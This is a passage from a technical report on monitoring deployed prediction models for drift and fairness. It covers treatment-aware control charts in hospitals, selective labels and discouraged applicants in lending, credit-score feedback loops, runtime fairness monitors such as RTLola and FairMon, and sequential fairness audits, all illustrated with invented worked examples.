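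Treatment patterns can then drift as doctors gain or lose trust in the model. If they come to trust it more and leave only 5% of the frail patients without an appointment, the correct weight becomes 20, but the chart still uses 10. The estimated predictive value falls from 50% to 32.5%, which would cause a false alarm. If doctors instead leave 20% of the frail patients without an appointment, the estimate rises to 85%, high enough to hide a serious deterioration. And if the pattern changes for only one group, the outdated weights create a gap between the groups' estimates.

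One remedy is to monitor the treatment patterns with a second chart and repeat the study when they change. This chart can react quickly, because the hospital knows at discharge who has an appointment but must wait 30 days to learn who returns. A harder problem arises when the model gets worse and doctors lose trust in it as a result, because the weights then become wrong just when the hospital needs the first chart.

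### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues compared the charts on simulated patients in twelve settings. After the 500th patient, the true risks under one of the two treatments changed by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected all patients, a subgroup that the charts tracked, or a subgroup that they did not track. They set the charts' limits to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. They report the detection delays only as curves.

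The naive chart was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Treatment had already lowered the positive predictive value in its data when the model went into use, so the chart was already closer to an alarm before anything went wrong, and its speed doesn't count in its favor.

Among the charts that correctly allowed for treatment, the overconfidence chart was consistently the most likely to detect the change. But the simulation favored it, because every simulated change moved high risks down and low risks up, which makes a model overconfident. These settings appear in an earlier version of the study, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*. The weighted charts also had an advantage, because the researchers assumed that the hospital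 had learned the treatment probabilities without error.

Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the change affected patients with appointments, and slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because doctors choosing freely left more patients without appointments and so produced more data about that group. The randomization was mild. If an appointment would cut a patient's predicted risk by 50 points, the chance of getting one was 95% when doctors chose and 73% under randomization. Still, more of these patients would miss a useful appointment. The earlier version of the study instead uses a hypothetical model that predicts nausea after surgery, and suggests that hospitals might agree to randomize treatment because nausea isn't life-threatening.

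### Watching only the untreated

The paper that discusses TREWS proposes a CUSUM that uses only untreated patients but needs no weights. It tests whether outcomes have changed among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. In the readmission example, suppose the model gives frail patients a risk of 70% and the others 30%. Among untreated patients, the chart would compare 7 returns out of 10 frail patients with 70%, and 15 returns out of 50 other patients with 30%. Both comparisons stay valid if doctors start treating more of the frail patients.

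The method works under conditional exchangeability. It also works if untreated patients are healthier than treated ones with the same score, as long as this difference stays constant over time. In that case the chart can detect a change, but it can't show whether a gap that existed at launch was real.

Feng and colleagues tested what happens when doctors suddenly start following a model more closely. A naive chart of the model's overall error rate had a false alarm rate far above the 10% target. The new chart met the target, except when the baseline was small.

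They then simulated a model that deteriorated most for the patients with the highest predicted risk. When doctors trusted the model most, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% had a 92% chance of treatment, and a weighted chart never detected the fault, even with the exact treatment probabilities. The new chart did better, but it also took longer to detect the fault as trust increased. This matters for fairness because doctors may follow the model more closely for one group than for another. That group then has fewer untreated patients, so a fault among its high-risk patients may take longer to detect.

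The researchers also ran the chart on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, using a model of nausea and vomiting that they had trained on patients from before the pandemic. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The alarm is hard to interpret because they had allowed a 20% chance of a false one and the hospital had meanwhile changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The researchers counted patients as treated only if they received at least two of these drugs, so the "untreated" group could include people who had received one, and a change in the number of such people could alter the group's outcomes.

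### When a lender never learns the outcome

Unlike a doctor's treatment, which changes an outcome, a lender's refusal prevents the outcome from occurring, because an applicant who gets no loan can neither repay nor default. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes (the labels) exist only for the people the system selected.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that statistical parity is unaffected. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) studied consumer loans. People from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of all applications but 19.7% of those funded. Those figures alone imply that their funding rate was about 0.89 times that of everyone else. To compare models on all applicants, however, the researchers had to generate synthetic funding decisions and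 defaults.

Equal opportunity depends on the missing outcomes. Here is an invented lender's record.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 500 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 450 | 360 |
| Refused | 500 | 600 |

The approval rate among those who would repay is

(approved and repaid) / (approved and repaid + refused but would have repaid).

If the lender looks only at people with known outcomes, the rate is 100% for both groups, because it approved all of them. If it makes no assumption about the refused applicants, the rate could be from 47% to 100% for group A and from 37.5% to 100% for group B.

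### Filling in the missing outcomes

The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. With a share of 5%, that is 25 people in group A and 30 in group B. Suppose 15 of them in group A and 24 in group B repay. Each represents 20 applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse, so about 300 such applicants in group A and 480 in group B would have repaid. The approval rates among those who would repay are then 60% and 43%, with 95% intervals of roughly 53–69% and 39–48%. This gives the lender good evidence of a gap that it could not have found in its ordinary records.

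In this example, 16 of the 55 extra loans default. The lender loses money, and the borrowers may be left with debts and damaged credit records from loans that the lender expected to fail. The lender can reduce the harm by approving only people just below its cut-off, but it then learns nothing about applicants further below it.

Continuous monitoring also requires the lender to keep making these loans. If it would otherwise refuse 20 people a month from a small group, it randomly approves one of them. It could approve a larger share of them, but setting that share by race might itself be disparate treatment.

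Bounds avoid this harm because they require no extra loans. If the lender assumes that between 50% and 90% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the approval rate is between 50% and 64% for group A and between 40% and 55% for group B. These ranges overlap, so the lender can't conclude that the rates differ. The assumption may also be wrong for the group that most needs protection, since unfairly refused applicants may repay at least as often as approved ones. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that fairness results for a selected population may not hold for everyone.

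The lender could also train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* suggests. This gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the second model learns from approved applicants and may be wrong about the people the lender refuses.

If loan officers make the final decision, the lender can use differences in their leniency to learn about applicants whom a strict officer would have refused. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 450 repay, and the lenient one approves 700, of whom 595 repay. The extra 200 loans produce 145 extra repayments, so about 72.5% of these borderline applicants repay. The lender can do this calculation separately for each group.

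This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, and that the officers don't affect repayment in other ways. The 72.5% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about ±12 percentage points, compared with ±6 if the lender could observe those 200 loans directly. The repayment rate for the 300 applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses remains unknown.

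The lender does not need to run an experiment, but it has to keep an arbitrary system in which an applicant's chances depend on which officer reviews the application. A fully automated lender with a single cut-off cannot use this method because it has no differences between officers to compare.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Even for approved loans, outcomes take time, and lenders often see defaults before repayments. Suppose 10% of borrowers default on a one-year loan, with defaults spread evenly over the year, and the lender can record a repayment only at the end. Six months after the lender makes a batch of loans, every known outcome in that batch is a default.

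This can create a gap between groups that default equally often. If the lender has made 100 loans a month to group A for five years and 100 a month to group B for 15 months, the default rate among loans with known outcomes is about 11% for group A and 25% for group B, because a larger share of group B's loans are too recent for repayments to show up.

The lender can avoid this error by judging every loan at the same age. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova counted defaults within five months. A shorter window gives earlier results but contains fewer defaults. In the example, a rise in one group's yearly default rate from 10% to 14% would raise its five-month rate only from 4.2% to 5.8%. The lender would get each loan's result seven months sooner, but would need about two and a half times as many loans to detect the change. If a group takes out few loans, waiting for the extra ones could take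 longer than seven months.

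## Lending decisions that change who applies

A refused applicant may not try the same lender again, and friends or neighbors who hear about the refusal may not apply at all. Loans also affect borrowers' credit scores, because repaying a loan usually raises a score and defaulting lowers it. A lender's decisions therefore change its future pool of applicants, and selection rates can move even if the software stays the same.

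### How the impact ratio can rise while a group loses loans

Suppose a lender approves 65% of applicants with strong credit records and 15% of those with weak ones, whatever their group. A larger share of group B's applicants have weak records, so the group's selection rate is lower. Over the next few years, half of group B's applicants stop applying. Most of those who stop have weak records, because the lender refused them most often. The table gives invented quarterly figures.

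| | Group A, both times | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with strong records | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| Applicants with weak records | 300 | 600 | 200 |
| Approved | 500 | 350 | 225 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Group B's approval rate now passes the four-fifths rule, but the group gets 125 fewer loans a quarter. About half of the lost loans would have gone to people with strong records.

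More careful statistics don't detect the harm that has moved to people who don't apply, because these methods all measure how the lender treats applicants. The z-statistic fell from 6.8 before the change to 1.8 after it, which is no longer significant. A betting test needs about 1,200 pairs of applicants to detect the remaining gap, compared with 130 for the original gap. A control chart centered on the old gap would show an improvement.

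### Discouraged applicants in US law

American courts have long recognized that applicant figures can be misleading in this way. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a woman challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The state argued that she needed figures on actual applicants, but the Supreme Court accepted national figures because women who knew they were too small might never have applied. Those figures showed that the requirements excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Court held that people who never applied for a job can still win relief if they prove that discrimination deterred them.

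The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule also make an exception for employers that discouraged a group from applying. In lending, federal rules have long banned statements that would discourage a reasonable person from seeking credit because of race, sex or another protected trait, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed narrowing the ban in November 2025. The ban mainly covers what lenders say to prospective customers, so it probably wouldn't apply to the lender in the example, whose refusals kept people away.

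### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

Loans that borrowers can't repay make this loop worse, so lending more to a disadvantaged group may not break it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) first modeled this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a lender sets an approval rate for each credit score and group, and the loans then change the group's average score.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1 and raises the borrower's score by 50 points, while a default costs the lender $4 and lowers the score by 100 points. Here is an invented group of 1,000 people.

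| Chance of repaying | People | Expected profit per loan | Expected score change per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | +$0.50 | +35 |
| 75% | 200 | −$0.25 | +12.5 |
| 60% | 300 | −$1.00 | −10 |
| 40% | 400 | −$2.00 | −40 |

Suppose a lender that only wants profit approves the top 10% of a group, and the group's average score rises by 3.5 points. If a statistical parity rule makes the lender match another group's selection rate of 30%, the average rises by 6 points instead. If that rate is 60%, the average rises by 3 points, which is less than with no rule. At 80%, it falls by 5 points.

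Liu and colleagues show that statistical parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, the profit-maximizing policy never lowers it. In the example, a default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice as much as a repayment raises it, so the lender stops lending well before the loans start to do harm. If the lender underestimates repayment, for example by giving people a 60% chance of repaying when 75% of them would, loans to them raise the average score, and the fairness rule does more good than the lender expects.

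This model covers a single round of lending. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when applicants return to the same lender with their new scores. It compares policies that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses, and finds that a fairer policy can turn out better for both sides.

In the example, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repayment. A loan to such a person earns nothing on average but raises their expected score by 20 points, so they tend to come back as a better customer. Lending to people slightly below 80% therefore costs almost nothing now and brings in profit later. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would, giving fairness too little weight is worse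 than giving it more. The result applies to fairness rules that never lower any group's approval rate. If the rule can also cut approvals in the better-off group, the lender's gain on one group must outweigh its loss on the other. On FICO credit score data, policies with low fairness weights did worse when the lender's loss included only the loans it made.

The result changes if the lender measures its loss by prediction errors. A borrower who defaults and drops from a 60% to a 20% chance of repaying becomes easier to classify, because refusing that person is usually correct. So a lender's accuracy can improve because its borrowers are worse off, and a monitor that tracks only accuracy would record this as progress.

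Both models assume that the same people stay in the pool. They explain how loans change scores, but not how refusals drive people away.

### Monitoring a system that stays fixed

A group of computer scientists, most of them at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, has built monitors for these situations. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents the simpler type, which treats the lender and its applicants as a Markov chain, a sequence of events in which the probabilities for the next event depend only on the current one. In the lending example, the chain moves from an applicant's group to an approval or a refusal, and from an approval to a repayment or a default. The monitor works without being given the probabilities, but they must not change.

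The user writes the fairness measure as arithmetic on these probabilities. For statistical parity, this is one group's approval probability minus the other's. After each event, the monitor outputs an interval for the result. It pairs each decision about one group with a decision about the other, averages the differences over n pairs, and adds a margin of

± range × √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where δ is the permitted chance of error and the range is 2, because a difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1. With δ = 5% and 1,000 pairs, the margin is 8.6 percentage points. That is wider than the 6.6 points of the confidence sequence described earlier, even though a confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee. The formula allows for the most variable data that the range permits, and real approval decisions vary less.

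The monitor needs about 2,950 applicants from each group to reduce the margin to 5 points. A group with 20 applicants a month would take 12 years to reach that number.

For equal opportunity, the monitor uses Bayes' rule:

P(approved | would repay) = P(repays | approved) × P(approved) / P(would repay).

The user must supply the last term, the share of all the group's applicants who would repay. The lender can't observe this share because it doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the result depends heavily on it. If the lender approves 40% of a group and 90% of those borrowers repay, the calculated approval rate among applicants who would repay is 60% if their share is 60%, but 43% if it is 84%.

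The researchers tested the monitor on simulated Markov chains for a bank and a college. The bank examples used statistical parity and equal opportunity. The college example used "social burden", the average amount that qualified students spend, for instance on tutoring, to reach the college's cut-off. This measure is useful for studying discouragement because people bear the cost before any decision. However, the experiment measured the average burden, not a gap between demographic groups. The intervals were centered on the true values in all three cases, and each update took between 13 and 54 microseconds on a 2017 laptop.

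A Bayesian version starts from the user's prior beliefs about the probabilities and learns faster if those beliefs are right. In the experiments, its intervals varied drastically with the chosen beliefs and often missed the true value, so a lender and a regulator with different beliefs could get different results from the same records.

The assumption of fixed probabilities rules out both retraining the model and the loop described at the start of this section. If the probabilities change, the monitor estimates an average over the whole period, as a confidence sequence does.

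In 2025, Henzinger and colleagues extended the approach to systems with hidden features, such as credit scores that an outside auditor can't see. The extension needs an enormous amount of data. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the interval for the approval gap still covered every possible value after about 700 million observations. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about a trillion. Much of this data is needed because the method uses a very cautious bound on how long the starting state's influence takes to fade. In a small artificial example, replacing a bound of 205 steps with the correct one of about 7 made the intervals much narrower.

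### Monitoring a population that the decisions change

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the population stays the same. Its monitor estimates the current gap between two groups' average credit scores as the bank's loans change those scores. It needs each applicant's group, score and loan decision and, if there was a loan, whether the borrower repaid.

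It also needs a change function, which gives the effect of each event on the group's average. In the lending example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 1 point, which raises the average of a group with N members by 1/N. A default lowers the average by the same amount, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

Write x_s for the score of the applicant in round s and C_s for the total change in the average after that round. After t applicants from the group, the monitor computes

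starting average = the mean of x_s − C_(s−1) over all t rounds

current average = starting average + C_(t−1).

Suppose a group's average score starts at 5 on a ten-point scale and defaults push it steadily down to 4. The plain average of all the scores along the way is about 4.5. The monitor adds each past drop back, which gives the starting average of 5, then subtracts the total drop of 1 to get the current average of 4.

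The intervals are wide at first. On a ten-point scale, with 1,000 applicants from each group, the margin for the gap is about 1.9 points. A margin of half a point takes about 14,000 applicants from each group. (A standard inequality for scores with a known minimum and maximum would halve these margins.)

The researchers ran the monitor on a simulated bank with three different starting gaps and two lending policies. Its estimates matched the true gap at every step, and each update took 3 microseconds. In the long run, the bank that maximized profit produced a fairer distribution of scores than the bank that enforced equal opportunity, which fits the warning from Liu and colleagues. In another simulation, an agency divided its limited attention among several locations, and incidents became more common where it gave less attention. The monitor tracked the gap between two locations in the chance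 of discovering an incident, and each update took 28 microseconds.

Real lenders would struggle to supply the change function. For example, the function might lower a score by 1 point after a default when the true drop is 2. Once the group has had as many defaults as it has members, spread evenly over time, the monitor's estimate of the current average will be about half a point too high. The interval doesn't reflect this error because it allows only for chance. The monitor also doesn't account for the delay before a borrower repays or defaults.

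Discouraged applicants cause a more basic problem, because the monitor relies on the assumption that every member of a group is equally likely to apply. If people with low scores stop applying, the monitor will overestimate the group's average score, since it uses only the scores of those who still apply. Henzinger and colleagues describe a similar loop in voice assistants, which work better for native English speakers. If other users give up on them, the training data will favor native speakers even more. But neither simulation includes people who leave.

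Predicting how fair a system will be in the long run requires some assumption about how it changes. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show this with a coin that lands tails every time until some unknown toss and heads every time after it. However many tails an observer has seen, the long-run share of heads could still be 100%. Without assumptions, a monitor can measure only how fair the system has been so far.

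### A guarantee at each moment or over all moments

Both 2023 monitors give only a pointwise guarantee, which holds at a moment chosen in advance. Cano and colleagues note that a pointwise monitor that runs forever is almost certain to be wrong at least once.

They give formulas for this guarantee and for the uniform one, which covers all moments together. The formulas are for a monitor that tracks one unchanging rate, such as a single group's approval rate. These are the resulting margins.

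| Decisions so far | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 points | ±0.32 points |

The stronger, uniform guarantee makes the margin a little more than twice as wide in both rows, so the ratio barely grows with time. Reaching the same precision takes about five times as many decisions. Henzinger and colleagues added uniform versions of their monitors for fixed systems in 2025, but the monitor for changing populations still has only the pointwise guarantee.

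### Writing fairness rules for live data

Engineers also need a practical way to compute a fairness measure from a company's records. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses RTLola, a language for writing rules about streams of events. Engineers have also used RTLola to monitor unmanned aircraft. An RTLola program lists the incoming data, defines the quantities to compute from them, and sets the conditions, called triggers, that raise an alarm.

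Their main test used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The researchers replayed records from Broward County, Florida, for people scored in 2013 and 2014. The program matched each score with any new offense in the following two years. It then compared groups on two measures: the share of reoffenders rated high-risk and the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. A gap of more than 10 percentage points on either measure triggered an alarm.

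Once the first two-year outcomes were complete, the program raised an alarm in less than a month about the gap between Black and White defendants, which stayed far above the limit. Baumeister and colleagues consider the initial two-year wait minor for a tool that courts use for many years. But everyone in the data had already received a score by the time of the alarm, so it could have helped only later defendants.

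To avoid alarms based on the first few cases, the program adds imaginary ones. Its estimate of a rate is

(observed cases + γκ) / (group size + κ),

where γ is the rate expected in advance and κ is the number of imaginary people. The COMPAS run used γ = 50% and κ = 100. If two groups are the same size and their true rates differ by 20 points, the estimated gap reaches the 10-point limit at about 100 people per group.

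This method can cause false alarms when the groups differ in size. Suppose the true rate is 30% in both groups, but one has 1,000 people and the other has 20. The estimates are 350/1,100, or 32%, for the large group and 56/120, or 47%, for the small one, so the program would raise an alarm about a fair system. Setting γ to the overall rate would avoid this, and RTLola allows γ to change as data arrive.

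The program has no stated false alarm rate either. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing κ and the limit by simulation. When a simulated company hired 50% of men and 20% of women, the program raised alarms steadily from about the 85th time step. It raised none when the company hired 50% of both. Another simulation compared ways of assigning students to university seminars. With κ = 80 and a 10-point limit, a random lottery triggered 187 times as many alarms as a method that deliberately equalized acceptance rates for men and women. The researchers treat such a contrast as a sign of good settings. But a lottery favors neither sex, so its alarms reflect chance, and an auditor looking for a biased procedure would count them as false.

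RTLola was faster than two database systems on the simulated seminar applications. With 500 applicants and a rule that compared men and women within each seminar, an ordinary SQLite database took more than 100 seconds.

The original COMPAS program is hard to write, at 30 lines for just the comparison among reoffenders. In September 2026, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, presented a tool that adds probabilities to the language and plots the results live. It reduces those 30 lines to 13, although the shorter program also leaves out the imaginary cases. A rule for statistical parity now fits on one line:

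`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: b) - approved.prob(given: ¬b)) > 0.1`

This rule raises an alarm when group B's approval rate differs from everyone else's by more than 10 percentage points. By default, it uses all past data. Adding a time window, such as the last 90 days, makes it respond faster to drift but leaves fewer cases from small groups.

FairMon can also read the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions, which large online platforms must supply. In December 2025, the share of Google Play Store decisions made automatically stayed above 90% for Italian and English content. For German content, it often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% on weekends. A likely explanation is that German-speaking moderators have weekends off. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the quality of moderation may depend on the language and the day, but the data don't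 establish this because they record how Google made each decision, not whether it was right.

Loading the data took far longer than checking a rule. Instagram reported about 5.5 million decisions on one day in November 2025, and downloading them took almost two hours. Selecting only the 380,000 relevant ones first cut the download time to eight minutes.

### What to record besides decisions

None of these tools can detect discouragement from approvals and refusals alone. The most useful data to add is the number of applications from each group. In the example at the start of this section, group B's share of applications fell from one half to one third. A bettor who began after the fall and knew the new share would need about 53 applications to reach a wealth of 20, compared with the 1,200 pairs needed to detect the remaining gap in selection rates. The count is available immediately, without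 waiting to see who repays. The count doesn't show why the share fell, and a change in the lender's advertising could produce the same alarm.

Lenders should also record withdrawn and unfinished applications, and when applicants gave up. Suppose 200 of group B's original 1,000 applicants had withdrawn after seeing a high interest rate, before any formal decision. If the lender left them out, the group's 350 approvals would give a selection rate of 44% instead of 35%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.88. American mortgage lenders already have to report withdrawn and incomplete applications.

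Data on credit records or other qualifications, broken down by group, help to distinguish a change in who applies from a change in how the lender decides. In the example, the lender still approves 65% of strong applicants and 15% of weak ones. At these rates, group B's original mix of applicants would again have a 35% approval rate, so the whole improvement came from a change in who applied. The comparison depends on an accurate measure of qualifications, because a credit score that underrates one group will make its missing applicants look weaker than they were.

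Finally, the lender needs a benchmark from outside its own records, such as the number of adults from each group in the area it serves. The ratio of loans per person in the two groups is then

ratio of loans per person = ratio of applications per person × impact ratio.

If the area has 10,000 adults from each group, this ratio was 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70 before group B's applications fell and is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 now. A count of all adults is a crude benchmark, because groups may differ in how many people want a loan or could repay one. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required a comparison with people qualified for the job. A change in the ratio over time is easier to interpret, because group differences in demand for loans and ability to repay usually shift slowly.

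For mortgages, the lender can also use public data on its competitors. If group B's applications fell at all of them too, the cause may be higher interest rates or a local recession. If they fell only at this lender, its refusals are a more likely cause, though some of the missing applicants may have found loans elsewhere.

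## One lender's fault under yearly, quarterly and continuous checks

The studies described so far used different data, so their detection times are hard to compare. This section applies all the checks to the same fault at a hypothetical lender. The lender gets 500 applicants a month from each of two groups, A and B, knows which group each person belongs to, and approves 60% of both. At the end of March, a model update cuts group B's approval rate to 45% and leaves group A's at 60%, so the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.75. Each month after that, the lender refuses 75 group B applicants it would have approved before the update.

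### What a yearly ratio hides

By the end of December there have been 675 of these extra refusals. Group B's approval rate for the whole year is

(3 × 60% + 9 × 45%) / 12 = 48.75%,

so the yearly impact ratio is 0.4875 / 0.60, or 0.8125. The lender passes the four-fifths rule after nine months of failing it.

The three good months at the start of the year are enough to cause this. If the groups began with equal rates and application numbers are steady, then

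pooled ratio = 1 − f(1 − r),

where r is the ratio after the fault and f is the share of the period that the fault covers. With r = 0.75, the pooled ratio falls below 0.8 only if the fault covers more than 80% of the year, so an update any time after mid-March would pass. Longer periods hide more. An auditor who used three years of records, as New York allows for hiring tools, would report 0.94. The next yearly audit would cover twelve faulty months and report 0.75, but by then the lender would have made 1,575 extra refusals.

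The yearly audit has enough data to detect the gap. A z-test on the same totals gives z = 12.4, far above the usual limit of 1.96, so an auditor who tested for significance as well as calculating the ratio would see the gap in January. With no extra effort, the auditor could also print the twelve monthly ratios next to the yearly one, which would show when the drop happened. The EEOC's federal guidelines allow pooling data over time when numbers are small, but this lender has enough applicants not to need it.

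A quarterly check of April to June shows a ratio of about 0.75, after 225 extra refusals. Chance would raise the measured ratio to 0.80 or more only about 3% of the time. The example favors the quarterly check because the fault begins on the first day of a quarter. If the update had come a month later, the ratio for that quarter would have been 0.83, which passes. The lender would then have learned of the problem at the end of September, after 375 extra refusals.

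### Betting on the same applicants

A betting test of equal rates takes applicants one pair at a time, with one applicant from each group. If the bettor always bets 0.294 on group A, each pair changes the logarithm of the bettor's wealth as follows.

| Result | Chance | Change in ln(wealth) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the applicant from A approved | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 | ln 1.294 = +0.2578 |
| Only the applicant from B approved | 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 | ln 0.706 = −0.3483 |
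| Same decision for both | 0.49 | 0 |

The best fixed bet is the difference between the first two chances divided by their sum, 0.15 / 0.51 = 0.294. The average growth per pair is

0.33 × 0.2578 − 0.18 × 0.3483 = 0.0224.

With a 5% false alarm level, the test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, and ln 20 is 3.00. If wealth is 1 when the fault begins, this takes about 3.00 / 0.0224 = 134 pairs. That is eight days of applications and 20 extra refusals, although chance can easily halve or double the time.

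A real bettor takes longer because it has to learn the approval rates. For rates of 50% and 35%, which are very similar to this lender's, Chugg and colleagues proved a lower bound on wealth that reached 20 only after about 1,070 pairs. For this lender, that would mean two months and 160 extra refusals. It is also generous to assume that wealth is still 1 when the update arrives. A bettor who had bet 0.294 since January would have lost nearly everything on 1,500 fair pairs, and would need about 1,600 more pairs after the update to reach 20. A version that restarts, with false alarms at least ten years apart on average, needs about 490 pairs with the best fixed bet.

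The lender could instead test the four-fifths threshold. The bettor's average edge per pair is then 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.03, compared with 0.15 in the test of equal rates. The best bet shrinks to about 0.075 and the growth to about 0.0011 per pair, so the test needs about 2,700 pairs.

| Check | Result | Time since the fault | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly four-fifths ratio | 0.81, no alarm | 9 months | 675 |
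| Yearly z-test | z = 12.4 | 9 months | 675 |
| Betting test of the four-fifths threshold | Wealth of 20 | 5.4 months | 405 |
| Quarterly four-fifths ratio | 0.75 | 3 months | 225 |
| Monthly z-test, corrected for twelve tests | z = 4.7 | 1 month | 75 |
| Betting test of equal rates, with restarts | Wealth of 60,000 | 1 month | 74 |
| Betting test of equal rates | Wealth of 20 | 8 days | 20 |

The betting rows all assume the best fixed bet.

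The quarterly ratio beats the betting test of the same threshold because it can raise an alarm without evidence that the shortfall is more than chance. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, the quarterly check would raise an alarm about half the time, while the betting test would have at most a 5% chance of ever doing so. The quarterly check is probably better for an engineer deciding whether to look at last month's update, but the betting test is better for a regulator who has to show that the lender is below four-fifths.

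Most of the improvement in the table comes from checking monthly instead of yearly, which requires no new mathematics. The corrected monthly z-test would find this fault at the end of April about 97% of the time. A betting test with realistic bets might not find it any sooner, though it needs no fixed schedule.

A faulty update is the easiest fault to catch before it does harm. The lender could have run the new model on March's applicants and compared the results with the old model's, as Upstart does in its disparate impact tests before each update. With 500 applicants from each group, a gap of 15 points would have been obvious, and the test would have caused no extra refusals. Live monitoring is for faults that such a test can't reveal, such as a change in who applies or a data supplier that starts sending incomplete records.

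### The same fault at a small lender

If the lender gets 20 applicants a month from each group instead of 500, the betting tests still need the same number of pairs. The test of equal rates then takes about 7 months, and the test of the four-fifths threshold takes about 11 years.

The yearly z-test now has 240 applicants from each group. It would detect the fault about 70% of the time, after 27 extra refusals. At best, the betting test would prevent seven of those refusals, but with realistic bets it could easily take longer than the yearly test. Its 5% false alarm limit does, however, cover all the years together. A quarterly four-fifths check would find a ratio below 0.8 in about 64% of faulty quarters, but also in about 7% of quarters without a fault.

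A small lender would do better to try out its updates on old applications first, or to share a test with other lenders that use the same vendor's model.

### An auditor who queries the model

An outside auditor usually can't watch applications arrive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* studies an auditor who can only submit cases to a model one at a time and read its answers. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using either the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, or a 2018 census survey of Californians. The auditor compared men and women with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and could submit at most 4,000 cases. The results are averages over 20 runs, each with the cases in a different random order.

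After each case, the auditor calculates a likelihood ratio:

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under the best-fitting rates with a gap above 5 points, divided by the likelihood under the best-fitting rates with a gap of at most 5 points.

The likelihood of a pair of approval rates is the probability of the observed decisions if those rates were true. Suppose the constructed lender has decided on 300 applicants from each group, approving 180 from A and 135 from B. Among pairs with a gap above 5 points, the measured rates of 60% and 45% fit best. Among pairs within the tolerance, 55% and 50% fit best. The observed decisions are about 21 times as likely under the first pair as under the second.

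The auditor reports a violation when the likelihood ratio reaches 16 (2.77 on the log scale) and compliance when it falls to 0.21 (−1.56). These limits come from Wald's formulas for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a violation. But Wald's guarantee applies when the exact rates under each hypothesis are fixed in advance. Here the auditor picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the data, so the actual error rates may differ from 5% and 20%.

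The comparison was with an auditor who submits as many cases as the budget and the pool allow, then measures the gap once. These results are for the more thoroughly trained of two models, and an inconclusive audit counts as wrong.

| Data and measure | True gap | Queries, sequential | Accuracy, sequential | Queries, fixed | Accuracy, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 1.00 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
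| California, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 0.75 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 0.70 | 4,000 | 0.95 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 0.20 | 3,362 | 1.00 |

The first row makes the strongest case for sequential audits, with the same accuracy from a twentieth of the queries. But a gap of 17 points is so far above a tolerance of 5 that a fixed sample of a few hundred cases would probably have been enough too. The advantage of a sequential audit is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap beforehand.

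The sequential audits that failed in the last row were all inconclusive, and none cleared the model, so the row is weaker evidence against them than it appears. The fixed audit also could not have been wrong, because its 3,362 cases were the entire pool of high-income people, from which the researchers had calculated the true gap. An auditor using those 3,362 people to judge a wider population would face real uncertainty about a gap only 2.5 points above the tolerance.

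Outright mistakes were rare except with the other model on the California data. Two of its 20 audits reported a violation, although its equal opportunity gap was less than one point.

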